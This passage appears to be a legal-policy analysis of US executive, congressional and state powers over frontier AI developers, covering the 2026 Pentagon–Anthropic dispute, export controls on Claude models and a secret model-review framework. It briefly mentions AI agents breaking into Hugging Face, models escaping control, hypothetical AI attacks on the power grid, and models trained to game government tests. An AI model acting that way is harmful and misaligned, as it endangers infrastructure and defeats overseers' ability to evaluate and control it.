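Frontier developers have foreign investors, customers and suppliers, so a government lawyer could find a foreign interest in almost any of them. It is harder to show that the threat comes from abroad when the worrying model belongs to a company in San Francisco. IEEPA also exempts "informational materials", and in 2020 two federal courts relied partly on the law's exemptions when they stopped Trump from using it against TikTok. An AI company could try the same argument about what its model writes.

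Trump tested the limits of IEEPA again in 2025, when he became the first president to use it for tariffs. On February 20, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 against him in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*. The government had relied on the words "regulate" and "importation", which are 16 words apart in the statute. "Those words cannot bear such weight," Chief Justice John Roberts wrote. The Court reasoned that regulating doesn't ordinarily include taxing, that Congress mentions tariffs explicitly when it means to allow them, and that none of the powers listed alongside "regulate" in IEEPA raises revenue.

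Rozenshtein credits the outcome to the major questions doctrine, which requires the executive to have clear permission from Congress before it claims a power of vast economic or political importance. But the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers* (2026) explains that only Roberts, Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett relied on the doctrine, while Elena Kagan, Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson reached the same result by reading the statute in the ordinary way. Roberts's statement that the doctrine has no exception for emergency statutes therefore doesn't bind lower courts.

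For AI, the ruling leaves IEEPA's core powers intact. The statute includes the word "prohibit", and the Court described the listed powers as ways of sanctioning foreigners or controlling Americans engaged in foreign commerce. An order forbidding a company to sell model access in China looks much safer legally than a tariff did. An order that used IEEPA to govern how the company trains models at home would look legally weaker.

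The Supreme Court might be less receptive to a claim under the DPA than to one under IEEPA. The three dissenters in the tariff case, Brett Kavanaugh, Samuel Alito and Clarence Thomas, thought that IEEPA clearly authorized tariffs. But all three had joined the 2023 decision that used the major questions doctrine to stop Biden from canceling student loans, a domestic matter. A president who claimed that the DPA, a 1950 production law, authorized AI licensing would also be making a domestic claim, and couldn't count on their votes.

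### Contracts and supply-chain exclusions

As a customer, the government can set conditions on what it buys. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the Defense Department 180 days to make all its AI contracts allow "any lawful use." Conditions like this don't require an emergency and carry little legal risk. A president could also require outside safety testing or better security for model weights. But a company can refuse the contract, so this power depends on how much the company wants government business.

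The government can also take the harsher step of excluding a supplier from contracts. One statute lets the defense secretary do this for national security systems if an adversary might use the supplier's products for sabotage or spying. The secretary must conclude that no milder measure is reasonably available, and must notify Congress. A 2018 law gives civilian agencies a similar power and normally requires them to let the supplier respond first. An excluded supplier can lose much more than its direct sales to the government, because defense contractors may drop its product too. But the Defense Department's statute covers only certain government purchases. It doesn't stop contractors from using the product in their other business, or let the secretary force the excluded company to change, share or stop training a model.

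Using the power against an American company over a disagreement about terms is legally risky, since Congress wrote these laws with foreign adversaries in mind. Rozenshtein adds that it's hard to call a company a supply-chain risk and also claim, as a DPA order would require, that national defense depends on its product.

### Classification

Under the rules that President Barack Obama set in 2009, officials may classify only information that the government owns, controls or pays someone to produce. The rules don't cover a model that a company built with its own money, so a president can't simply declare it secret. Officials can classify their own test results, and they can hire a company to do secret work, whose staff then need security clearances.

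Nuclear weapons are the exception, because the Atomic Energy Act restricts information about their design no matter who produced it. In 1979 the government used the law to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article on how hydrogen bombs work, then dropped the case after similar material appeared elsewhere. A model that could explain how to design a bomb might fall under this law. Bullock and colleagues thought the government was somewhat unlikely to use it on AI without new legislation. Even if it did, the secrecy rules would limit who sees the model, and the company could keep improving it in private.

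### An order to halt all large training runs

Suppose a president orders every American company to stop its largest training runs tonight, because AI systems have started improving themselves faster than their developers can follow. The framework that courts would use comes from *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the 1952 case about Truman's seizure of the steel mills. Justice Robert Jackson wrote a separate opinion in it that later courts have treated as the leading guide to presidential power. He sorted presidential actions by their relation to what Congress has done:

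- When Congress has authorized the action, the president's power is at its greatest.
- When Congress has neither granted nor denied the power, the president acts in a "zone of twilight", and the result may depend on events more than on legal theory.
- When the action conflicts with what Congress wants, the president's power is "at its lowest ebb".

The president's lawyers would look for a statute to put the action in the first category. Export controls don't cover domestic training, and IEEPA requires a foreign interest and a foreign threat. The lawyers might try section 606(c) of the Communications Act of 1934, which lets a president seize or shut down certain electronic "devices" in a national emergency. Bullock and colleagues say these devices might include computers and servers, but they think a president is unlikely to use the power. A court would also have to accept that Congress gave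 the president control of data centers in a law about radio.

The Defense Production Act (DPA) is probably the better choice. A careful lawyer would avoid the word "halt" and instead write an order allocating the largest data centers to defense work for 90 days, such as finding and repairing software flaws in banks and power stations. This would leave no capacity for training. The order might survive in court if the government really needed that much computing power for repairs, but if the repairs were a pretext, the companies would say so and could cite the president's own speeches as evidence.

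Without a statute, the argument depends on what Congress's silence means. Frazier (2026), in *The End of the AI Binary*, puts presidential vetting of AI models in Jackson's lowest category. Congress has held dozens of hearings on AI since 2022 and has so far chosen not to require checks before release. A training halt is more drastic, so on Frazier's reasoning it would belong in that category too.

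This argument infers a lot from Congress's inaction. Congress had voted down a presidential power to seize plants in labor disputes before Truman seized the mills, but it hasn't voted down a power to stop training runs. Courts have sometimes taken silence as consent. In *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), the Supreme Court let the president suspend Americans' legal claims against Iran under the deal that ended the hostage crisis. IEEPA's text didn't authorize this, but related laws suggested to the Court that Congress accepted such actions. That case was described in the 2026 tariff ruling as "exceedingly narrow", so it is weak support for a training halt. Still, a halt seems to fit the twilight category better than the lowest one.

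The strength of the president's claim to act as commander in chief would depend heavily on events. The claim would be fairly strong if an AI system were already attacking the power grid. A forecast that next year's models will be dangerous would give a court much less reason to defer. Even during the Korean War, the Supreme Court ruled against Truman, who had argued that a steel strike would endanger troops in the field.

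An unlawful order can have significant effects before the courts stop it. Truman held the steel mills from April 8, 1952, until the Supreme Court ruled against him on June 2. Trump announced his first IEEPA tariffs on February 1, 2025, and kept collecting them for about a year, because the lower courts that ruled against him suspended their own decisions during the appeal. An eight-week halt to AI training would cover much of the time a typical training run takes. But the companies would have strong reason to ask a judge to suspend the order, and the judge could do so within its first week.

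### How far do the existing laws reach?

Frazier argues more broadly that no current law lets the president require companies to submit models for approval before release. He says Congress didn't write the DPA or the emergency statutes for that purpose, so it would have to pass a new law. Bullock and colleagues, by contrast, thought export controls and the DPA could both contribute to licensing the release of models. They rated further use of export controls for AI oversight as likely and further use of the DPA as reasonably likely. They also say they deliberately included doubtful candidates.

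The two positions are compatible, because Frazier is writing about a general permit system and Bullock and colleagues mostly about its parts. Frazier looks right about the permit system, but a president can get close to one by requiring licenses for foreign access, making government testing a condition of federal contracts, and demanding companies' own test results under the DPA. A company could escape all three requirements only by giving up its foreign users and government customers and withholding its test results, which no frontier developer could easily do.

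A president has the least authority over training and internal use, because most of these powers apply when something changes hands, such as when a company sells access, ships a chip or signs a contract. In an intelligence explosion, the most important activity would happen inside the company before it sold anything.

The ratings below assume an order aimed at an American frontier developer. Legal risk means the likelihood that a court would block the order.

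| Power | Speed | Scope | Legal risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| **DPA: priority orders** | Days | Narrow. The government gets an existing product first. | Low |
| **DPA: new terms for an existing model** | Days, then litigation | Moderate. Could remove limits on government use. | Medium |
| **DPA: forced retraining, surrender of weights or a training halt** | Days, then litigation | Very wide if courts allowed it | High |
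| **DPA: information gathering** | About three months in 2023–24 | Information only | Low to medium |
| **Export controls** | Immediate, by letter | Wide wherever foreigners are involved. Misses purely domestic training and use. | Low to medium |
| **IEEPA** | Immediate once the president declares an emergency | Foreign transactions and property | Low for foreign dealings, high for domestic training |
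| **Contract conditions** | Weeks to months | Companies that want government business | Low |
| **Supply-chain exclusion** | Days to weeks | Certain government purchases, with wider commercial damage | Medium to high in a dispute over terms |
| **Classification** | Immediate for the government's own information | Government work and nuclear weapons design | High for a privately built model |
| **Constitutional power alone** | Immediate | Whatever the president claims | Very high, except perhaps during an attack |

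## What happened when the US government used its powers in 2026?

The Trump administration began 2026 opposed to regulating AI. By August it had tried to cut an American AI company off from its government and military customers, forced two of that company's models off the market, delayed a competitor's model, and written a secret procedure for reviewing new models. Officials threatened to use the Defense Production Act but instead relied on procurement law, export controls and informal pressure.

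### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). It had loosened its usual terms for national security customers but kept its bans on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Those bans conflicted with Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's "any lawful use" policy.

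On February 24, 2026, Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company until February 27 to accept all lawful uses. (The dates come from a later court opinion summarized in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).) Hegseth threatened to use the DPA if Anthropic refused. In an excerpt reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Anthropic, the Pentagon, and the Defense Production Act*, Rozenshtein called this "an enormous escalation" from Biden's reporting rule.

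Anthropic refused on February 26. Hegseth then used procurement law, which was easier because the government can stop buying a product without making the company do anything. On February 27 he announced that he would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk and that no company doing business with the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic," as Xinhua's *U.S. judge rules Pentagon blacklisting of Anthropic unlawful* (2026) reports. Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave those already using it six months to phase it out. OpenAI signed its own contract to supply AI for the Pentagon's classified systems within a day of the government's move, according to the Center for American Progress.

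Hegseth claimed far more power than procurement law gives a defense secretary. A company that built radars for the Air Force and used Claude to run its payroll would have had to drop Claude altogether. The formal documents issued the following week were narrower. On March 3 Hegseth determined that using Claude in the department's systems "presents a significant supply chain risk," and Anthropic received notice by email the next day. On March 6 the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

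Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had made two designations under different laws. Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco suspended the measures before the end of March, about a month after Hegseth's announcement, and barred them permanently on August 27. She found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for refusing the Pentagon's terms and that Hegseth had violated the governing statute. She treated the retaliation as punishment for protected speech, according to CBS News' *Judge rules Trump administration illegally punished AI firm Anthropic*.

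The second court, the federal appeals court in Washington known as the D.C. Circuit, reached the opposite result. On September 25 a panel voted two to one to uphold the other designation, which the department had made under the 2018 law on excluding risky suppliers. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote that the department had "ample support" for concluding that Claude's continued presence in its systems was a security risk of the kind the law covers. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

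As the rulings stand, the Pentagon may keep Claude out of its own systems and out of its contractors' Pentagon work, but the administration may not enforce the wider boycott. Neither ruling is necessarily final. The Associated Press expected the government to fight Lin's decision (*Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*, 2026). On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case it had lost. It argued that the panel had given the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive, and that Hegseth had skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). On November 20 Morse predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive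 Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). The prediction rests on only three major cases since 2018 in which the full court reversed panel rulings that favored the executive, which is a small basis for a forecast.

The Pentagon demanded Claude without two restrictions, never got it, and ended up ordering its staff to remove Claude. Other agencies were slow to follow or never did. In September, *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) reported that many of them still used Claude in some capacity. Rozenshtein had thought in February that a credible threat might be enough to change the company's behavior, but it was not enough to change the company's position on the disputed terms.

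The threat may have worked better on companies that were watching than on its target. A presidential memorandum of June 6 extended it to other suppliers by letting the government end contracts with those whose conduct repeatedly conflicts with administration policy. The same memorandum forbids the use of advanced AI for "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities" against US citizens, but such surveillance was already prohibited. The ban therefore concedes little to Anthropic, which had wanted to rule out mass surveillance that the law might permit.

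### The order Trump canceled and then signed

While the Pentagon case was in court, Anthropic gave the administration a different reason to care about its models. In April it announced Claude Mythos, a model unusually good at finding flaws in software, and gave access only to selected partners such as banks and large technology companies. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then the outgoing head of the Federal Reserve, soon called Wall Street's chief executives to an urgent meeting about it (O'Brien, 2026, *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one*).

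White House officials drafted an executive order in response. Most of it told agencies to strengthen their own computer security. The disputed section set out a voluntary process for unreleased models. A developer could ask whether its new model counted as a "covered frontier model" and, if it did, give the government and some "trusted partners" 90 days of access to find and repair vulnerabilities before its release. The National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and the security of classified networks, would run the secret tests that set the threshold for a covered model.

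On May 20 the White House invited the heads of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to watch Trump sign the order the next afternoon. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that the White House called off the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some executives were already on their way. Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects of it." He said the United States was ahead of China and everyone else, and that he didn't want "to do anything that's going to get in the way of that lead."

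David Sacks, who had recently left his job as White House AI adviser, had called Trump that morning. He reportedly told him that people in the AI industry worried voluntary reviews would turn into licensing and help China catch up. An unnamed source gave a simpler explanation, that Trump "just hates regulation." Both accounts could be true, since Trump may have already disliked the order and needed little persuading.

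Not everyone around the president agreed with Sacks. Bessent reportedly wanted the order signed, and a few days earlier the former Trump strategist Steve Bannon and more than 60 other figures from Trump's political movement had asked for mandatory testing. The objections to the order had some merit. A company that joined a voluntary 90-day review would release its model later than a competitor that didn't, and the policy analyst Neil Chilson pointed out that companies had recently released six models within three months, which raised the question of whether the government could test them all. Frazier and Rozenshtein thought the security benefits outweighed these drawbacks.

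Work on the order soon resumed. One draft in the government's files is dated May 24, three days after the canceled ceremony. Trump discussed the text with Sacks and White House staff on June 1 and signed it the next day without a ceremony. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* reports that Sacks had won a shorter review period of 30 days and had kept the process voluntary when others wanted it mandatory. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google praised the order.

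The signed order includes a disclaimer that nothing in its section on frontier models "shall be construed to authorize" a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Sacks and another official had pushed for such language, though the leaked May draft already contained the same sentence. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* describes the disclaimer as forbidding agencies to impose licensing. But the wording only stops officials from citing this section as permission to require a license. They could still require one if another law permits it.

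Heath (2026), in *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*, warns that the order lets the government rely on its broad discretion and avoid both ordinary rulemaking and the courts. A company would have trouble suing over a requirement that doesn't officially exist. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute liked the voluntary process but worried that the NSA's director could "weaponize" the choice of covered models against a company the government was fighting, such as Anthropic.

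### Two models withdrawn and one delayed

On June 12, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, without using the order. According to the Brennan Center, Fable was the version that Anthropic had opened to the public. To keep foreigners out, Anthropic had to withdraw both models from everyone. It restored them on July 1, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner 2026), so the withdrawal lasted 19 days. No court ruled on the matter in that time.

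The White House had written on social media on June 2 that it was "NOT conducting oversight of all new models." The disclaimer in the June 2 order did not protect Anthropic, because the Commerce Department was using a separate law. The order's voluntary process could not have handled the problem either, because agencies were only ten days into the 60 they had to design it. Frazier and Rozenshtein had warned in May that a White House with no settled procedure would improvise under pressure, which they called "a recipe for overreach." After the withdrawal, *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* (Hendrix, 2026) also argued for a more stable system.

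The government intervened with OpenAI two weeks later. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on June 26, but at the government's request it started with a small group of partners "whose participation has been shared with the government." Sam Altman announced the change as "bad news." On July 8, 12 days after the limited launch, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI permission for a broad one. The government had cited no law and issued no order that OpenAI could challenge.

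The two companies had different reasons to comply. Anthropic would have broken federal law by continuing to serve foreign users. As far as outsiders can tell, OpenAI could legally have refused, but the Center for American Progress and Cato both see the action against Anthropic as an implicit threat to other developers.

People with different politics concluded that the government now had a licensing system in practice. The left-leaning Center for American Progress argues that no single step created one, but that the president had come to determine what standards new models must meet, who gets early access and when the public can use them. Conner wrote both that analysis and the later Lawfare article, so the two are not independent confirmation. But *What Should Be Done* (2026), from FAI, a technology think tank friendlier to the right, had reached much the same view by June 26. Adam Thierer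 of the R Street Institute, which favors free markets, told Semafor that the administration seemed likely to produce something "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than its predecessor had.

The comparison with licensing fairly describes how OpenAI behaved in June, but it is less clear that a company needs permission to release a model. Under an ordinary licensing law, a company that released a model without a license would face a known penalty, and one that met the standards would have a right to a license. OpenAI faced no known penalty and had no right to approval.

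The Center for American Progress also concedes that restricting Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. It is hard to judge whether the restriction made anyone safer. Klare notes that experts expected other companies, including some in China, to develop similar hacking abilities soon, so the delays could have helped only if defenders used those few weeks to fix their software.

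### The framework that nobody may read

The government finished its voluntary procedure on schedule. The seven-page "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" is dated July 31. On August 4, officials told a handful of technology companies that the government wouldn't publish the framework, although officials planned a public event to promote it.

Most of what outsiders know about the framework comes from people who attended the meetings. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it applies to closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private, if they have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. It doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art," and it excludes models that anyone can download. A later Axios *Scoop* (2026) reported that even the companies in the meetings were essentially relying on memory, after seeing a draft and sending back changes. The framework contained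 no process for them to report publicly on harm that a model causes before its release, such as the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents.

In his October article for Lawfare, Conner asks which models the framework covers, who has access to its text, and whether a participating developer may still share a model with foreign governments. The last question matters to allies such as Britain, whose banks run much of the same software as American banks. In August, Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) had reported that nobody could say which trusted partners would get models early or whether they would include any foreign governments.

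Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that opposes the concentration of executive power, requested the text under the Freedom of Information Act on August 7 and then sued (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). In September it narrowed its request to four kinds of record, including those that identify the framework's legal authority. The administration declined to produce the key documents despite an agreement that month (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*). The administration's letter of October 30 listed 30 records totaling 60 pages and withheld every page. Its grounds for withholding the framework itself included the exemptions for classified information and internal deliberations (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records*).

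The NSA has reason to keep its hacking tests secret, because developers who saw them could train their models to get whatever scores they wanted. But the government could publish the definition of a covered model, the deadlines and the criteria for choosing partners without exposing the tests. On August 3, five Democratic senators asked the administration for its standards and legal authority, with an unclassified answer due within 30 days, according to the law firm Spencer Fane.

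Secrecy also weakens the framework as a rule. A company that has never seen it can't prepare a model to meet it, and Semafor reported that some in the industry worry that companies left out of the briefings might not volunteer. Officials can also change how they apply the framework without outsiders noticing.

### What Trump says about superintelligence

By autumn Trump was praising "super intelligence" in nearly every statement on AI. On September 22 he told the United Nations that he would encourage the technology rather than rein it in (Stan, 2026, *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN*). A week later he ordered federal agencies to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence." On November 6 he declared himself "100 percent in favor of Super Intelligence" and offered to work with states that wanted more of it (Previty, 2026, *Donald Trump Declares He's '100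 Percent in Favor of Super Intelligence'*). In late November he announced that the term would be mandatory in the United States, according to Sputnik's *Trump Says Term 'Super Intelligence' Will Be Mandatory for Use in US* (2026). His order binds only agencies, as Stanciuc (2026) noted in October in *President Donald Trump says anyone using the term 'artificial intelligence'*, so he has no evident way to impose the term on anyone else.

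Trump uses "super intelligence" as a new name for all AI, including a chatbot that answers questions about taxes. His November 6 statement was an endorsement of the AI industry and its growth, not a decision to build AI that far surpasses people. Nothing in these statements suggests that he has a separate policy for that kind of AI, and they fit the reason he gave in May for canceling the order.

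Treating the administration as a single actor makes the events of June hard to explain. In May it rejected a voluntary review for fear of slowing American companies, and three weeks later it forced one of them to withdraw its best products. The reversal is easier to explain if Bessent, Sacks, Hegseth and the Commerce Department wanted different things and prevailed at different times. In that case, a president's general enthusiasm for AI is a poor guide to what the government will do about a particular model.

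### Was it easier to stop a release than to make a rule?

In these cases, the government found it much easier to stop or delay a model than to write a review procedure. The Commerce Department took two models off the market with one directive, and a request was enough to postpone a third. Officials needed nearly four months after the Mythos announcement to write a seven-page voluntary procedure. During that time, one signing ceremony was called off and the review period was cut by two thirds. In November, officials were still refusing to show anyone the procedure.

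A finished model gives the government something specific to act on. The company has a launch date and waiting customers, and it loses money with each week of delay, so it would rather settle quickly than dispute the government's statutory authority. A rule, by contrast, has to cover models that don't exist yet, so every company and every faction in the White House has a reason to fight over it.

The same advantages make stopping a release a limited achievement. Both restrictions ended within three weeks. Nobody knows whether the companies would have accepted six months of restrictions, or whether a judge would have let the government enforce them for that long. Anthropic's conduct gives some reason to doubt that the companies would have complied. It obeyed the export controls at once, but when the Pentagon's measures threatened much more than a few weeks of sales, it went to court and was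 still fighting them in October.

The events of 2026 offer almost no evidence about whether the government can direct research inside a company, because it hardly tried. Hegseth's demand concerned the terms on which the Pentagon could use Claude, and the dispute moved to procurement law before anyone tested whether the DPA lets the government force a company to retrain a model. The June measures decided who could use finished models, but did not limit how companies trained the next ones or how much of the work they gave to AI.

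That omission matters because the government's most forceful actions against any AI company did not visibly slow the activity that would drive an intelligence explosion. Anthropic reports that the share of its research done by AI rose steeply between March and August, while the company was fighting the Pentagon in two courts and had its best models off the market for 19 days. The share might have risen faster without those actions.

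The unwritten permit system might still last. OpenAI's wait for approval in July set a precedent, and a future president could demand longer waits to slow AI, or could speed it up by ending the practice without repealing anything or explaining why. Frazier and Rozenshtein complained in May that AI policy depended on whom the president had talked to last, and they concluded that stability would have to come from Congress.

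## What can Congress and the states force, block or leave undone?

Congress could give AI policy the stability that Frazier and Rozenshtein wanted, but it has not yet imposed general rules on frontier developers. Lawmakers can still limit a president without passing a law, and states can regulate AI companies while Congress does nothing.

### How Congress limits a president

Refusing to grant new authority takes Congress the least effort. Opponents of a bill to license frontier models need to defeat it only once, whether in committee, on the House floor or in the Senate, where most bills need 60 of 100 votes to overcome a filibuster (a delaying tactic that prevents a final vote).

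Congress also controls federal spending. Barack Obama ordered the closure of the Guantánamo Bay prison in January 2009, but it was still open when he left office, largely because Congress forbade him to spend money to move detainees to the United States. A president who ordered inspections of data centers could run into the same problem if Congress refused to pay for inspectors.

Canceling an order is much harder. Congress once let a single chamber overrule some executive decisions, but the Supreme Court ended that practice in 1983, so Congress now usually has to override a veto to cancel one. In 2019 both chambers passed a resolution to end the emergency that Trump had declared to pay for a border wall. Trump vetoed it, and the House fell short of the two thirds needed to override him. A president could also veto a resolution to end an emergency declared over AI under IEEPA.

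Congressional committees can also investigate and subpoena documents and testimony. The majority party usually controls the subpoenas. The five Democratic senators who asked in August 2026 how the administration reviewed new models were in the minority, so they could not compel an answer.

### Who benefits when Congress does nothing?

Congressional inaction hinders a president who wants to regulate AI broadly, because a permit system needs a new law. It leaves more freedom to a president who acts under an existing law. When the Commerce Department used a 2018 statute to force two Anthropic models off the market in June, Congress could have stopped it only by passing a law, probably over a veto. Continued inaction is also enough for a president who wants to leave companies alone.

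Congressional deadlock therefore makes improvised orders under old statutes, or no rules at all, more likely. But some statutes, such as the Defense Production Act, have an expiry date, and a president loses the powers they grant if Congress doesn't renew them.

Inaction also leaves room for the states. A state can regulate business within its borders unless federal law overrides its rules, which is called preemption. California, New York and Illinois have all passed laws on catastrophic risks from frontier AI. They require developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and Illinois also requires outside audits. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes the limits of these laws. Elon Musk's xAI complies with California's by publishing a bare-bones document, and the state has no realistic way to demand a better one. In Illinois, companies will choose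 and pay their own auditors, which gives the auditors a reason to go easy on them. States can force companies to disclose more, but none of these three laws slows AI development.

### The failed moratorium

Many Republicans and AI companies wanted Congress to stop states from writing their own AI rules. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have kept states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Senate Republicans tried to make the moratorium easier to accept. According to *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order* (Bullock, 2025), their final drafts exempted laws on children's online safety and put federal broadband money at risk only for states that took a share of an extra $500 million. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

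Opposition to the moratorium was less complete than the vote suggests. Senator Ted Cruz, its main champion in the Senate, voted to remove it after a compromise with Senator Marsha Blackburn collapsed. By November, Republican lawmakers were promoting preemption again, as Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*. House leaders hoped to attach it to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes, but negotiators left it out of the final text.

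Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws on December 11, 2025, but it could not cancel any of them. Under the Constitution, federal statutes, treaties and the Constitution itself take precedence over state law, and an executive order is none of these. A federal agency can sometimes override state law with a regulation, but only if Congress gave it that authority. The order instead directed federal officials to act against state laws by other means.

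One means was to sue, and the order created an AI Litigation Task Force in the Justice Department to do so. The task force could argue that state laws "unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce," conflict with federal regulations or are otherwise unlawful (Federal Register, 2025). Bullock thought the commerce argument weak. In a 2023 case about pork, the Supreme Court held that a state law generally survives such a challenge unless it deliberately favors the state's own businesses over outsiders, and the main AI laws don't do that. An older test lets judges strike down a law whose burden on commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. But a judge who used that test to strike down an AI safety law would have to overrule the legislature's view of what makes its residents safer. The argument about conflicting federal regulations was limited because few federal AI regulations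 existed.

Bullock expected the threat to withhold money to have more effect. Congress set aside $42.45 billion for broadband in 2021, and more than $21 billion was likely to remain after states had paid for building networks. The order made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for the remainder, as far as federal law allowed. States could answer that Congress had set the formula for dividing the money and never mentioned AI. In November 2025 a federal court in Rhode Island accepted a similar argument against the Transportation Department, which wanted states to help enforce immigration law in return for grants. But the broadband statute protects the agency's decisions unusually well, so states might lose. California and New York can afford to wait years for their money, but a small rural state may not be able to, so it might give in even to a threat that would fail in court.

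The order also asked two independent agencies for help. It told the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard, although that agency regulates telecommunications and AI is not a form of telecommunications. It told the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to explain how its ban on deceptive business practices overrides state laws that force AI models to give false answers. This was aimed at a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination, meaning unlawful bias in automated decisions about things like jobs and loans. Bullock found nothing in that law that required a false answer.

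### How the order fared

Agencies missed three deadlines on March 11, 2026, including those for the FTC's guidance and the Commerce Department's list of onerous laws, according to Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026). The FTC eventually voted on July 1 to seek comments on a proposed statement. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026), the statement would treat a law like Colorado's as preempted wherever the law conflicts with federal regulation. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law.

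The Justice Department moved to join xAI's suit against Colorado. Its main argument, which the order hadn't named, was that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection because it required companies to prevent unintended differences in outcomes by race or sex while allowing some discrimination meant to increase diversity. On May 14, before any court had ruled, Colorado replaced the law with a milder one based on notifying people.

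This was the administration's best result of the year, but it is hard to know how much the lawsuit contributed. Colorado's Democratic governor, Jared Polis, had signed the original law but disliked it so much that he supported federal preemption to get rid of it.

Minnesota went ahead with a ban on tools that turn ordinary photographs into fake nude images, with a penalty of $500,000 per violation. xAI sued on free-speech grounds five days before the ban took effect, and the Justice Department supported the company, according to *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (Constantin, 2026). On September 4 a judge refused to suspend the law, mainly because xAI had waited nearly three months to sue. The judge did not discuss whether the free-speech argument was likely to succeed, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. xAI has appealed.

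ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reports that states were regulating AI more six months after the order. The order may still have discouraged legislators from introducing some bills, though this would be hard to measure. But the president, whose party controlled both chambers of Congress, spent a year trying to get rid of state AI laws and did not get the statute he needed.

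The White House sent Congress its own proposal in March. Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states* quotes the proposal's claim that AI development is "an inherently interstate phenomenon" that states should not regulate. The proposal would still let states keep their zoning authority over AI infrastructure. A county that refuses to permit a data center may slow AI more than any of the three state safety laws, though the developer can look for another county.

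### What the Great American AI Act would add

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the most serious federal proposal in June 2026. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* was a discussion draft, which lawmakers circulate for comment before introducing a bill. It would have given CAISI, the Commerce Department body that tests frontier models, a firm legal basis and the power to write binding rules. It would also have authorized $100 million a year, although Congress would still have had to provide the money in a spending bill.

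The draft would have required developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations to publish their safety plans, report dangerous incidents and submit to audits by organizations that CAISI licensed. It defined a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The harm had to come from the model helping someone make certain weapons, committing cyberattacks or other crimes without human oversight, or escaping control. Auditors would have judged whether a company had reduced these risks enough for the model's expected benefits to outweigh them.

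Bullock points out that under this draft, CAISI could penalize a company for not hiring an auditor or for withholding records, but perhaps not for ignoring what the auditor found. A president facing the hypothetical hacking model would have learned more about it, and sooner, but would have gained no clear power to order the 90-day delay.

In exchange, the draft would have stopped states for three years from "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. Nobody was sure how many laws that covered. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that, according to Trahan's office, the draft would have overridden a California law that makes companies summarize their training data. Industry, civil society and labor groups opposed the draft. Bullock called the draft's federal framework the best yet proposed but thought the draft would do more harm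 than good unless its sponsors narrowed its preemption of state laws.

On July 23 Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues, three Republicans and three Democrats in all, narrowed the proposal by introducing its frontier AI provisions separately as the FRONTIER Act. Scott Franklin, a co-sponsor, says in Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) that which companies the bill covers depends partly on their spending on AI research. That may work better than counting computing operations, since a company with better algorithms can build a dangerous model with less computing power. The bill would block additional state duties for developers in only three areas: transparency about risks, outside auditing and incident reporting.

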